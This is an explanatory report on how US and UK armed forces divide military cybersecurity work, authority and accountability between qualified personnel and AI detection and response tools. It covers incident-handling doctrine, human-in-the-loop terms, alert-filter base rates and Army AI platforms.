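# How responsibility for military cybersecurity is divided between trained professionals and AI systems

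## What is being divided between people and AI?

Military cybersecurity means keeping an armed force's computers and networks running and its information secret. It also includes breaking into or disabling someone else's systems when a government orders it. Armed forces have long given this work to trained people who hold a qualification for their job and act under authority delegated by a commander. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does much of the work of detecting intrusions and is starting to respond to them, and programmes exist to let it carry out attacks. The United States has published more than any other country about how it organises this work, so most of the vocabulary is American.

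### The network and the four functions

The US military's networks are collectively called the Department of Defense Information Network, or DODIN. In *What is the DoDIN and Why is It So Special?* (2024), JFHQ-DODIN, the headquarters then in charge of protecting it, counted over 15,000 networks and cloud environments and more than 3.2 million endpoints, which are the laptops, servers and other devices where a connection ends. The DODIN supports payroll, aircraft refuelling, shops on bases and the operation of weapons. *Strategic Cyberspace Operations Primer* (Hillebrand and Ault, 2023), a US Army War College teaching text that closely follows joint doctrine, also lists smartphones, radio-frequency tags, industrial control systems, isolated laboratory networks and the computers built into weapons. The department also rents space in commercial clouds that its users do not actively manage.

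This variety matters when considering whether to hand decisions to software. Software that disconnects an infected office laptop interrupts one person's work for a morning, but if it disconnects the controller of a fuel pump, it may keep aircraft on the ground.

The work on and through such a network comes down to four functions.

| Function | What it involves | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting | Closing weaknesses before any particular threat appears | Installing patches, encrypting stored data, blocking traffic on unused router ports |
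| Detecting | Finding an intruder or a malicious program and working out what it is | Examining alerts, hunting for intruders who have set off no alarm |
| Responding | Containing the threat, removing it and restoring what it damaged | Isolating a computer, disabling a stolen account |
| Attacking | Degrading, disrupting or destroying someone else's systems | Disabling a command network, altering data so that physical equipment fails |

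US doctrine divides the work a little differently, into the three missions of running and securing the network, defending it, and conducting offensive operations. Planners assign each operation to a mission by its purpose, whatever tools or techniques it uses. Detection and response both count as defence, but they should be considered separately when AI is involved, because a false alarm wastes an analyst's time, while a mistaken response can cut people off from a working system they need.

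Responding inside one's own network also differs from responding outside it. Hillebrand and Ault use the doctrinal term *internal defensive measures* for defence inside one's own network. *Response actions* are also defensive, but they happen outside that network without the permission of the other system's owner, and can go as far as physically damaging an enemy's equipment. The organisation that runs a network may generally defend it from the inside on its own authority, as long as this doesn't harm anyone else's systems. Any action outside the network needs a military order. Offensive operations go through the same kind of authorisation as operations in the physical domains, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2023).

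An attack usually needs long preparation. Doctrine uses a separate term, exploitation, for getting into an adversary's system without permission, staying there and mapping it. This work may do no damage, and it can support either an offensive operation or a response action.

### Task, authority and accountability

Being responsible for military cybersecurity can mean doing the work (the *task*), having the right to decide that it goes ahead (*authority*), or answering for the result (*accountability*). For example, an analyst is responsible for reading alerts, a duty officer for deciding whether to shut down a server, and a commander for the outcome if the wrong server was shut down.

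Armed forces already make these distinctions, though they word them differently. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) defines authority as the right and power to judge, act or command, and accountability as the acceptance of the outcomes of action or inaction. Commanders may delegate some or all of the responsibility for tasks, but they keep overall responsibility. Under the U.S. Army's command manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), commanders can delegate authority but "cannot delegate responsibility". The two documents agree in substance, but the Australians use "responsibility" partly for the task, while the Americans use it for what remains with the commander after both task and authority have been delegated.

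An Australian commander is accountable in this sense for what happens under their command "regardless of their personal knowledge, contribution or fault". This accountability is mostly about correcting problems rather than punishing people. The Australian Defence Force traces most errors to misunderstood expectations, or to a gap between what people expected and what a unit could do, and the accountable person must fix these. Both descriptions also fit problems with software that people understand poorly.

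Suppose an AI system at an air base reviews the night's login records, a task an analyst used to do, and marks a maintenance laptop as probably compromised. The duty officer decides whether to disconnect the laptop, using authority delegated by the commander. If the officer disconnects it, it turns out to be clean, and the morning's flights leave late as a result, the commander answers for the delay. Someone on the DODIN is always accountable in this way, as JFHQ-DODIN describes 45 areas of operation, each with a designated commander or director who is accountable for it.

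The commander might go further and order the system to cut off any laptop it marks between midnight and six, without waking anyone. Describing this as the commander using their authority in advance fits doctrine better than describing it as the machine acquiring a little authority. Under the U.S. Army's scheme, a subordinate who receives authority is accountable to the commander for how they use it, and a program has no rank or duty that would let it be accountable to anyone. The commander is still responsible for the late flights under either description.

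Writers on civilian AI are less strict about this. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper on handing work to AI systems, defines delegation as allocating tasks together with a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, so in principle all three could pass to a machine along with the task. The command doctrine of the two armed forces does not allow all three to pass to a machine. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), on research teams that mix people and AI, separates these elements in a way that suits a military network better. In its scheme, a critic may identify a problem without having the authority to stop the work.

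### Rules, classifiers and agents

How much a person still has to decide depends heavily on the kind of software doing the task. For example, somebody might log in to the same air base's network at three in the morning from an address abroad.

A *fixed rule* might block every connection from that address. The person who wrote the rule made the decision, perhaps months earlier, and the software applies it the same way every time. People still have to choose good rules and notice when one is out of date, for example because the address now belongs to a supplier.

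A *trained classifier* is a program that has learned from many past examples to tell suspicious events from ordinary ones. It gives the login a score, perhaps 0.87 out of 1. No person wrote the rule that produces this score, but people must decide what the system does with it. They choose each action and set its confidence threshold, which is how sure the system must be that an attack is real before it takes that action. If the base sends an alert at 0.6 and blocks automatically at 0.95, this login goes to an analyst, who decides what to do. If the commander had set the blocking threshold at 0.85, the system would have blocked the connection before the analyst saw it.

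An *AI agent* is a program built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using software tools. The US Army has begun to use agents in its cyber work. An agent told to investigate the login might check the user's travel records, compare the programs running on the laptop with yesterday's, conclude that someone has stolen a password, disable the account and write up the case, all without anyone having specified those steps. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes agents as having more discretion in how they do the job because people instruct them in vague, incomplete ordinary language. Before the agent starts, somebody must set its goal, choose which accounts and tools it can reach, and list the actions that need a person's approval.

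Real products mix all of these. An agent may look up a classifier's score and then add a fixed rule to a firewall. In that case no person wrote the rule, so the earlier reassurance about fixed rules no longer applies.

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, approaches the same distinction from robotics. He uses "automation" to mean carrying out predefined tasks and "autonomy" to mean adapting to situations the designers never programmed. When testing a website for weaknesses, for example, an older scanner crawls the site and flags whatever matches a known signature. An agent picks out promising parts of the site, writes its own attack code, runs it and interprets the outcome. He worries that buyers will mistake an automated tool for an autonomous one and supervise it less, even though it cannot cope with anything new and attackers look for situations its makers did not foresee.

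He also grades security tools from Level 0 (no tools at all) to Level 5 (full autonomy), on a scale adapted from self-driving cars. His 2025 grades for particular products are now dated. A more lasting drawback for military use is that the scale gives one grade to a whole system, even though a system may need different supervision for each task it performs.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for supervising AI systems come from the debate over autonomous weapons. With a person *in the loop*, the system waits for that person to approve each action. With a person *on the loop*, the system acts without waiting for approval, but the person watches and can stop it. With people *out of the loop*, nobody approves the system's actions or watches to stop them while it runs.

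The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to the categories in Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons. A "fire and forget" missile counts as in the loop because a person selected the target, even though the missile uses autonomous functions to reach it. A weapon that selects and engages targets by itself once someone has activated it is out of the loop.

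Cyber operations use terms from the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, but the directive does not cover them. It lists "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" first among its exclusions. Even for weapons, Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, officials and commentators often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. The department instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service interprets this as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which need not mean manual control of it. The wording may change, since a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The department does not appear to have published an update since.

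People also use the labels loosely. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says they routinely conflate terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Mayoral-Vilches uses "in the loop" broadly, for any point at which a person can veto, including a review well after the machine has done its part. He applies this to XBOW, an AI system that topped a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where people report security flaws to companies. Its maker advertised it as needing no human input, but the maker's own security team reviewed the findings before submitting them, so Mayoral-Vilches concludes that XBOW was never fully autonomous. The narrower definitions let us say more exactly that a person was in the loop for submitting each report, but apparently not for each probe that produced it.

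The labels apply to actions, so one system can have several at once. In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government similarly wrote that the right level of human judgment can differ "even across different functions in a weapon system".

Back at the air base, a single agent might read logs all night with nobody watching. When it finds the stolen password, it disables the account while a duty officer looks on and can reverse the step. It then proposes shutting down the server that schedules fuel deliveries, but must wait for the officer's approval. Within perhaps ten minutes, people have been out of the loop, on the loop and in the loop, with the same software running throughout. If the agent had traced the intruder to a computer in another country and proposed disabling it, the duty officer could not have approved that. A commander may also adjust these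 settings to the circumstances, and allow during an attack what needed approval the day before.

Such an arrangement combines a high level of automation with a high level of human control, which the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, cited in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, considers possible. Even where nobody watches the agent, a person decided that it could read those logs unsupervised.

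The useful question is therefore which military cybersecurity decisions can pass to AI, under what conditions, and who is then responsible for them. Asking whether people or AI should run the whole field is too coarse, because there is no reason to expect the same answer for blocking an address, disabling an account and attacking a foreign network.

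## How have trained professionals controlled military cybersecurity?

Armed forces built their controls on network defence around people. They expect staff to qualify before judging alerts, limit what each person may decide, divide the work so that colleagues can catch mistakes, and record who made each decision.

Suppose a US Army depot has a server that schedules spare parts deliveries. At 2:10 on a Sunday morning, a supply clerk's account logs in from an address nobody at the depot has used before. The clerk may be travelling, or somebody may have stolen the password.

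### Qualifying for the job

The analyst who examines this login should hold a *work role*, a defined cyber job with its own tasks, skills and qualification standard. The scheme is based on three documents, according to the Department of Defense's introduction to it. A 2020 directive defined the cyber workforce and its framework of roles, and a 2021 instruction set out how to identify and track the people needed. The Department of Defense's *Cyberspace Workforce Qualification and Management Program* (2023) sets the requirements a person must meet to fill each role, and it cancelled a 2005 scheme that had organised people by the functions they performed for a system. Each role now has core tasks, plus additional tasks that matter little or not at all to success in the job, according to a Department of Defense (2025) guide. Supervisors decide which additional tasks a position needs.

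People qualify by first showing that they know the subject, through education, training or a professional certificate, and then showing on the job that they can do the work. According to *8140.03 Implementation*, an unofficial guide to the manual, they have nine months for the first stage and twelve for the second. Anyone who misses a deadline without a waiver has to stop doing the role's work. The Department of Defense updates the list of accepted qualifications separately, and its *DoD 8140 Supplemental Guidance* gives 19 September 2025 as the effective date of version 2.1.

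A certificate is weak evidence that an analyst will interpret an unusual login correctly. Completing the on-the-job stage is better evidence, but a new analyst may have been in the post for most of a year by then. Mark Gorak, a senior official in the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants to test people before hiring them. *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he would have candidates perform the job's actual tasks under a time limit on a cyber range, a practice network.

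The organisations that monitor networks must also show that they are competent. A depot usually relies on a security operations centre, the team that watches a network, examines alerts and starts the response to an incident. It also has a *cybersecurity service provider*, which monitors networks and responds to incidents for the units that subscribe to it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyber Incident Handling Program* (2012) required providers to be certified. To certify them, evaluators scored them on 51 measures, 18 of which were in the highest priority group.

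### Accepting the server's risk

Long before the login, the *authorising official* decided that the server was safe enough to connect. This is the senior person who formally accepts the security risk of running a system. Suppose the scheduling software works only on an old operating system. Assessors report the weakness and how an attacker might use it. The official may then refuse the risk or accept it for a limited time, perhaps on condition that only computers inside the depot can reach the server. The formal acceptance is called an *authorisation to operate*.

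The assessors find the weakness, but the official decides whether the Army can accept the risk and cannot later say that the assessors made that decision. If the depot's staff then quietly open the server to outside connections, they are running a risk that no one with the necessary authority has accepted.

Commanders can also refuse risks. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command, said at a conference that he would not accept an AI agent's configuration change that he did not understand, because it might cut off the radio of a soldier under fire (Lawrence, 2026, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*).

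Authorisation has followed the Risk Management Framework, a sequence of steps that begins with preparing for the work and categorising the system and ends with authorising and monitoring it. In September 2025 the department, which had just begun to call itself the Department of War, announced a replacement, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. The Department of War complained that the old framework depended on "static checklists and manual processes" and assessed a system only as it stood at one moment. The new construct has five phases:

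- **Design:** engineers build security into the plans.
- **Build:** they put the secure design into practice.
- **Test:** testers validate the system and put it under stress.
- **Onboard:** staff turn on continuous automated monitoring as the system enters service.
- **Operations:** dashboards and alerts show threats as they appear.

The official's decision remains part of the new process. In the DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a chart matching the new phases to the old steps places "Authorize" in the onboarding phase. In 2026, the department was still overhauling both the framework and the authorisation process, according to its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, in GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*.

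The announcement set out aims rather than results, so it is too early to say that the construct makes servers safer. Under the old process, though, the official might have learned about the depot's server from a two-year-old report. A live display of the server's missing patches would make it much harder for the official to claim not to know about them.

### Directing the defence

US Cyber Command is at the top of the chain of command for network defence. General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the command and the National Security Agency, told senators in April 2026 that the Department of War Cyber Defense Command operates, secures and defends the department's networks under Cyber Command (Rudd, 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*). The Cyber Defense Command was formerly called JFHQ-DODIN, and its recent documents may call the DODIN the DoWIN. Its commander, Stanton, also directs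 the Defense Information Systems Agency, which supplies much of the department's shared technology.

Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 8530.01* (2016), global, regional and component authorities direct defence inside the network. A component is a large part of the department, such as a military service or a defence agency. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe three tiers, with Cyber Command at the global level, the components' service providers in the middle, and bases and other local sites at the bottom. The depot is a local site, so it takes direction from the Army's provider, which takes direction from Cyber Command.

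Cyber Command directs units through military orders. A warning order tells them to prepare, a tasking order gives them a job, and a fragmentary order changes an existing order. If a serious flaw appeared in the depot's scheduling software, Cyber Command could order every organisation using it to install a patch by a certain date and report when it had done so. Cyber Command also sets the department's *cyber protection condition*, a network-wide alert level, and sends out signatures that help sensors recognise known attacks, according to the Department of Defense's *Cyber Incident Response* (2023).

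The people who issue these orders generally don't administer the server. A general at Cyber Command doesn't have its password but can order the depot's administrator, who does, to patch it, and the administrator must comply. This division makes it harder for one careless or disloyal person to do great damage, but it also takes time because an order has to pass through several organisations before anyone acts on it.

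When local defenders need help, Cyber Command may send a *cyber protection team*, a military unit that works with local staff to hunt for intruders and defend important networks. There are too few teams to visit every depot, so Cyber Command works with the regional commands to identify the systems that military plans depend on, and sets priorities accordingly. It would have more reason to send a team to the supply server if a division were about to deploy with the depot's parts.

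### Judging the login

The rules for handling the login come mostly from the 2012 manual, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff still list. The 2023 Department of Defense instruction also applies, and it divides the work into preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and post-incident activity.

If a sensor detects the login first, its alert must go to a point of contact the organisation has chosen in advance, who must make sure somebody reviews it. If a night-shift worker at the depot notices something odd first, the worker must step away from the computer, touch nothing and report it. This is because opening a file can change the record of when it was last used, and that record may later be evidence.

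The analyst at the service provider then has to decide whether this *event* (anything unusual) is an *incident* (something harmful enough to need a response). The analyst checks the address the login came from, the time, the account and what else the account did, and telephones the depot to ask where the clerk is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also require that the analyst be able to reach somebody who understands what the system is for. An analyst several states away may see only a server name and need the depot's supply officer to explain that the server controls tomorrow's deliveries.

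The analyst assigns each event to one of ten numbered categories. The category and the likely impact determine how quickly the analyst must alert the next tier.

| What the analyst finds | Category | Deadline for the first notice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing certain yet | 8, investigating | 2 hours |
| Somebody tried to get in and failed | 3, unsuccessful attempt | 4 hours |
| Somebody got in with the clerk's ordinary account | 2, user-level intrusion | 15 minutes if the impact is high, 2 hours if moderate, 4 hours if low |
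| Somebody gained an administrator's powers | 1, root-level intrusion | The same as for category 2 |

An analyst may start with category 8, "investigating", but must also record a provisional guess at the real category and cannot close the case until a definite category replaces category 8. If the clerk turns out to be in a hotel with a work laptop, the case becomes category 9, an explained anomaly, and the analyst must record the explanation. These rules prevent a tired analyst from dismissing an awkward alert by leaving it unresolved.

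Technical staff judge the impact of an attack together with operations staff. In one example from the manual, communications staff report that an attacker reached three megabytes of data, and operations staff find that the data belonged to a family support group and that its theft does not affect operations. At the depot, the theft of one clerk's account could look minor in a technical report but seriously affect operations. The manual also imagines an Army division that cannot fight because it cannot order repair parts.

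The 2023 instruction adds a more detailed assessment. Staff rate the loss of service from one to seven, locate the activity within the network, estimate recovery time and consider which other parts of the department depend on the system. This assessment helps commanders set priorities when several incidents happen at once. It is less useful in the first 15 minutes, when the analyst may know little beyond an address and an account name, so the Joint Chiefs ask for a quick first assessment that staff can correct later.

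### Disconnecting the server

By half past two the clerk, reached by phone at home, has denied logging in. Disconnecting the server would stop the intruder from using it but would also halt delivery scheduling. Switching it off would erase its memory, which may hold traces of the intruder's programs. The intruder would learn from either step that somebody had noticed.

Under the 2012 manual, nobody may shut down or disconnect a system before preserving its data unless the service provider or the command authority has authorised it. The exception is a machine that starts destructive activity, such as deleting files or formatting its drives, which staff should shut down quickly. The manual also tells staff to remove a compromised machine before reporting the incident, if necessary. Somebody must still authorise the disconnection, but it need not wait for the report.

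The officer making the decision usually has choices short of disconnection. Staff could disable the clerk's account, block the address, or isolate the server from everything except the computers that issue delivery orders. The 2023 instruction tells them to weigh six things:

- what the intruder could steal or damage
- the need to preserve evidence
- the need to keep services available
- the time and resources each option would take
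- whether it would contain the incident fully or partly
- how long it would last

These criteria help organise the decision, but someone still has to judge whether a morning's deliveries matter more than the evidence in the server's memory.

The 2012 manual allows the lowest suitable command to choose the response. For example, a base commander can approve one for the base. Cyber Command can redirect the response if the incident is one of a set that affects the whole department. A commander may also prefer to leave the server open and watch what the intruder does, perhaps to help an investigation. The commander must coordinate this with the service provider, the authorising official and higher command, because an intruder who stays on the depot's server may move on to someone else's. The depot's commander can therefore accept a morning without deliveries to the depot, but has less freedom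 to risk other people's networks. The depot needs separate approval to attack the computer from which the login came.

The 2012 manual also says that an automated detection system can contain an incident. The Joint Chiefs still required coordination with the service provider and left people with the authority to approve a disconnection.

### Telling others and keeping a record

Suppose the duty officer at the provider authorises staff to copy the server's memory and then isolate the server. Technical reports, which help other defenders find and fix the same problem, now go up in parallel with operational reports, which commanders use to understand how the incident affects their missions. If the depot's provider rates the intrusion as high impact, it has four hours from discovery to send an initial report to the next tier and six hours to enter it in the department's central incident database.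 Everyone must send these reports over a different network, in case the intruder is reading the depot's email.

User-level intrusions also go to military criminal investigators or counterintelligence staff, who decide whether to open a case. If the server is important enough to military operations, the unit also sends an urgent report to senior leaders. The Joint Chiefs of Staff prioritise speed over detail in these reports. In 2012, under the old manual, Department of Defense organisations had an hour to report a possible loss of personal data to the federal government's civilian response team. Since 2023 the department has barred them from reporting incidents to that team directly, and Cyber Command does so instead.

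The military must report its most serious incidents to Congress. The 2023 instruction ranks incidents from level 0 to level 5, and those at level 3 or above, which are at least likely to harm national security or another major public interest, count as major incidents. Cyber Command must validate that judgement and notify the responsible committees within seven days of the department having reasonable grounds to believe a major incident has occurred. It must send a fuller report 30 days after the first notice. One stolen password at one depot would probably fall well below this level, unless the investigation found the same intruder in many other places.

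The first person to respond starts the written record, noting the time, the state of the server, who owns or uses it, who was present, and every command run on it, with the name of the person who ran it. Later reports add how the intruder got in, what information was lost and what staff did about it. If the depot's commander asks on Monday why the trucks aren't moving, the record should show who isolated the server and what that person knew at the time.

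After an intrusion like this one, staff must rebuild the server from trusted media before reconnecting it, though they may patch it temporarily if the mission cannot wait. They should normally find the cause first, because a fresh copy of the same faulty setup would let the intruder back in. The service provider closes the case, but Cyber Command can reopen it, so the provider doesn't have the final say on whether it handled the incident properly.

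### How the UK places the risk

The UK Ministry of Defence also separates the people who run networks from those accountable for the risk, but it assigns that accountability differently from the United States. Before 2023, a project normally sought accreditation from security specialists, much as an American project seeks authorisation. Under the ministry's Secure by Design policy, introduced that year, a programme's senior responsible owner and the later owners of the equipment manage its cyber risk and are accountable for it throughout its life.

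If the depot were British, the person who let the old operating system stay in use would therefore also be under pressure to keep deliveries moving. That owner cannot treat security as a one-time test set by someone else, but an owner who is late and over budget has a reason to accept too much risk. The American official is further from that pressure, though the Pentagon's own complaint about checklists suggests that officials at that distance can end up completing paperwork instead of judging the risk.

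The UK has been slower to unify its military cyber work under one command. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command to coordinate work spread across the armed forces. The National Cyber Force, a partnership between the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies, is largely responsible for offensive cyber operations. Staffing is a problem in the UK too. The National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that one in three cyber security roles across government was vacant or filled by temporary staff, although that figure covers much more than defence.

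### Too few people and too many old systems

The American system depends on having a qualified person available at each step, and often there isn't one. Vincent reports that in November 2026 Gorak counted 79 defined cyber work roles, up from 76 a year earlier, and a shortage of 24,000 people in a workforce of about 240,000, or about one in ten. The total does not show which jobs are empty, which matters because an unfilled planning job may delay a document, while an unfilled night shift may leave the depot's alert unread until Monday. The reporting deadlines would not help, because they run from the moment somebody becomes aware of an incident.

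Rudd told senators about a related problem at Cyber Command, whose own teams meet the required readiness standards but are "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment". He traced this to the command's early years, when the department did not fully foresee what sustained operations would require. The two statements cover different groups of people, so the shortages should not be added together, but they suggest that training existing staff better will not be enough. Davies wants to use technology and make better use of skilled people, according to Graham (2026), in *‘We have to throw technology at the cyber problem,’ Pentagon CIO says*.

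The procedures are also dated. The 2012 manual still places Cyber Command under US Strategic Command, an arrangement that ended in 2018, and a footnote describes the department's catalogue of malicious software as under development. Staff do not always follow the procedures, either. The US Government Accountability Office found in November 2022 that the department's incident reports were often incomplete, and that the department could not always show that the right leaders had heard about critical incidents.

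The systems themselves may be the hardest problem to fix. Stanton said in September 2026 that for three decades the department had failed to treat its networks and data like a weapon system and had put off maintaining them. He said operators could no longer postpone patches and upgrades. Lawrence also reports that Stanton estimated a tenfold increase in previously unknown vulnerabilities and warned that attackers using AI can now combine several seemingly minor weaknesses into a serious attack.

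This is awkward for a system in which officials accept risk one server at a time. The official responsible for the depot may reasonably accept an old operating system on a machine that only schedules parts. Another official may accept a weak password rule on the network that connects the depot to a headquarters. A named official is responsible for each decision, but an intruder can use both weaknesses together, and neither official may have considered that combination. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recognised in 2012 that a risk one organisation takes may be "a risk shared by many". Postponed maintenance gives an intruder more such combinations to try, and the department does not have enough people to look for them.

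## What changes when AI does the detecting?

An analyst could examine the suspicious login at the depot only because a program had first picked it out from many ordinary log entries. Security teams have long relied on software for this sorting. AI software can also investigate what it finds and close an alert before anyone sees it.

### Signatures, anomalies and investigations

The simplest approach is to look for a *signature*, a known mark of an attack. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) describes a detection rule as a standing query that software runs against every log record as it arrives. One public rule reproduced in the paper raises an alert when somebody uses a standard Windows program to encode a file, because intruders can use that function to smuggle data out. Administrators use it too, and the log record may look the same in both cases, so the analyst has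 to decide whether the match is innocent. At the depot, a signature would have caught the login only if somebody had already listed the address as hostile.

In *anomaly detection*, a program learns from past records what usually happens and scores events by how much they differ from it. The clerk's account logging in at 2:10 on a Sunday from a new address would score highly even if nobody had ever reported that address, but a login from the clerk's first business trip would also score highly. The analyst has to decide whether the activity is hostile, and a score helps less with this than a signature, which is at least tied to a suspected threat.

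*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) compared five ways of ranking alerts on eight datasets. Ranking alerts by how rare their type was did not do significantly better than chance. Ranking them by severity worked better, as did ranking them by how many alerts, or how many different types of alert, occurred around the same place and time.

Unlike the two methods above, a language-model agent can look for more evidence when it has too little. Given the login alert, it might search for other activity from the same address, check what the account opened, look up the address's reputation and write a report recommending that the analyst close or escalate the case. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a move from passive monitoring, which checks fixed data streams against fixed rules, to active monitoring,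 which widens the search to related users and machines.

When an AI agent collects the evidence for a case, the analyst judges the finished case. If the agent is also allowed to close alerts by itself, the analyst judges only the cases it escalates.

### Ten million events a day

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a military network records 10 million events a day, including 100 hostile events that are each a separate intrusion. A detector catches 99% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so it raises 99 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Spending ten minutes on each alert would take about 1,680 hours a day, which is a full eight-hour shift for 210 analysts.

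Only about 1% of these alerts are real, since 99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) is roughly 0.01. The detector is rarely wrong about any one event, but harmless events outnumber hostile ones by about 100,000 to one, so most alerts are false. Catching every attack would add only one true alert a day, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove 5,000 false ones. Judging an alert by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare attacks are is called the *base-rate fallacy*. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with working out what this fallacy means for intrusion alerts, and calls it a main cause of alert fatigue two decades later.

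Now suppose the team adds an AI filter that discards 95% of the false alerts and 2% of the true ones.

| Each day | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts reaching analysts | 99 | 97 |
| False alerts reaching analysts | About 10,000 | About 500 |
| Analyst time | About 1,680 hours | About 100 hours |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1% | 16% |
| Real intrusions the filter discards | 0 | 2 |

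The detector misses one real intrusion, and the filter discards two more before anyone sees them. On these numbers, the filter is still well worth having. A team with only 100 hours and no filter could check about 600 of the alerts and, choosing at random, would see about six of the 99 detected intrusions. With the filter it would see 97, although analysts will not recognise every real attack they look at.

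Real conditions can be harsher than in the example. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite measurements from one working operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them corresponded to true attacks, a hundredth of the share in the example. Another 49% correctly matched a detection rule, but the activity had a business reason. A more accurate detector would not remove these alerts, because the rule found what it was written to find, so somebody has to know why the activity was legitimate. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on sorting alerts with several cooperating agents, gives the breach of the US retailer Target as a case in which staff overlooked important warnings among the noise.

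Comparable military figures are hard to find. Major General Jacqueline McPhail, who commands the organisation that runs the US Army's networks, said in August 2026 that it faces 1.2 million cyber attacks a day, according to *The Army Positions Its Networks, IT and Schoolhouse for a Complicated Future* from AFCEA, a military communications association. AFCEA does not report what she counted as an attack. If she counted every blocked probe, the number is a poor guide to how many alerts need an analyst.

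### Who sets the filter?

Somebody has to choose how many intrusions the filter may discard. In the example, suppose a looser setting would drop only 80% of the false alerts and 1% of the true ones. The filter would pass on one more intrusion a day, but analysts would also have about 1,500 more false alerts to check, which would take 250 hours. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on what an intruder could reach. It probably is for a network that controls weapons, but may not be for one that carries a base shop's stock list.

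Setting the filter is therefore a security decision. An engineer can measure how many alerts of each kind a setting would discard, but in the American system only someone with the authority to accept risk can accept the intrusions it would miss. If the engineer adjusts the filter until the night shift can handle the alerts, without that person's approval, the organisation is running a risk that nobody has accepted.

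The decision to close an alert is easy to overlook because it changes nothing on the network. Brian Hermann, who is in charge of acquiring cyber tools at the Defense Information Systems Agency, said in 2026 that the department was not ready to let AI make defensive decisions independently at scale, according to MeriTalk. But a filter that discards alerts before anyone sees them is already making defensive decisions, even if it never blocks an account. The reporting deadlines offer little protection, since a discarded alert never triggers them. It also leaves no case for Cyber Command to reopen.

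Experience with ordinary detection rules suggests that people lose track of such decisions. When a rule produces too many false alarms, analysts usually add an *exclusion*, an instruction not to alert in a particular circumstance. In one case, upgrades to Microsoft's antivirus program kept setting off a rule about deleted tasks, so a maintainer told the rule to ignore machine accounts. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of detection rules, and found that maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions remain in force after three years.

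Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection covering a particular attack technique. An intruder without special privileges could exploit 64.1% of the exclusions based on a file's name or location just by choosing a suitable filename. The study covers a public collection rather than a military one, and individual exclusions were often sensible. But an analyst with a noisy rule has an immediate reason to add an exclusion, and nobody has a similar reason to remove it a year later. A trained filter could develop the same kind of blind spots each time staff retrain it to raise fewer alerts, and they would be harder to find because no line of text records them.

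Checking a random sample of the discarded alerts is a slow way to find the attacks the filter misses. In the example, the filter discards about 9,500 alerts a day, two of them real. Analysts would need nearly 17 hours a day to recheck 100 of them, and would find a real intrusion about once every seven weeks. Planting harmless test attacks would show more quickly what the filter discards, at least for the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

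The depot's authorising official could own the setting for the depot's server. But a filter at the Army's service provider may screen alerts from many sites at once, and no local official can accept a risk for all of them. Someone at the provider's level or above should own the general setting, and local officials should be able to demand a looser one for systems they cannot do without.

### What the US Army has fielded

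Cyber Command first had dedicated funding for AI programmes in 2026, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Its Army component, Army Cyber Command, started earlier and has described its tools in more detail than most.

Its main source of data is Gabriel Nimbus, a platform that collects log records from across the Army's networks. AFCEA's *Big Data Enables Artificial Intelligence on Army Networks* reports that the Army had doubled the number of devices sending it records in nearly real time. Lieutenant General Maria Barrett, who then led Army Cyber Command, said that responding to an incident on a network without the right sensors was like walking into an empty room, with nothing to describe. AI does not solve this problem, because a detector cannot flag an intruder on a machine that sends no records.

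The Army has added two AI tools to the platform described in *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026). NimbusAI is a workflow engine that flags likely threats for analysts, and GuardianGPT is a conversational interface that lets soldiers question the data in ordinary language. An analyst might ask which accounts logged in from new addresses overnight, instead of writing a database query. Captain Ryan Brown, who works on the platform, said NimbusAI shifts a soldier's attention from digging through data to "assessing an already-identified threat" and lets one analyst do the work of many.

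Garrett's article is the Army's own account and gives no performance figures. Brown's description applies only to threats that the software has identified. An analyst searching the data by hand might have found something else, and somebody still needs time to hunt for what the tools have not flagged. With GuardianGPT, the analyst also has to check that the software turned the question into the right search. If it searched the wrong hours or left out a group of machines, an empty result would be falsely reassuring.

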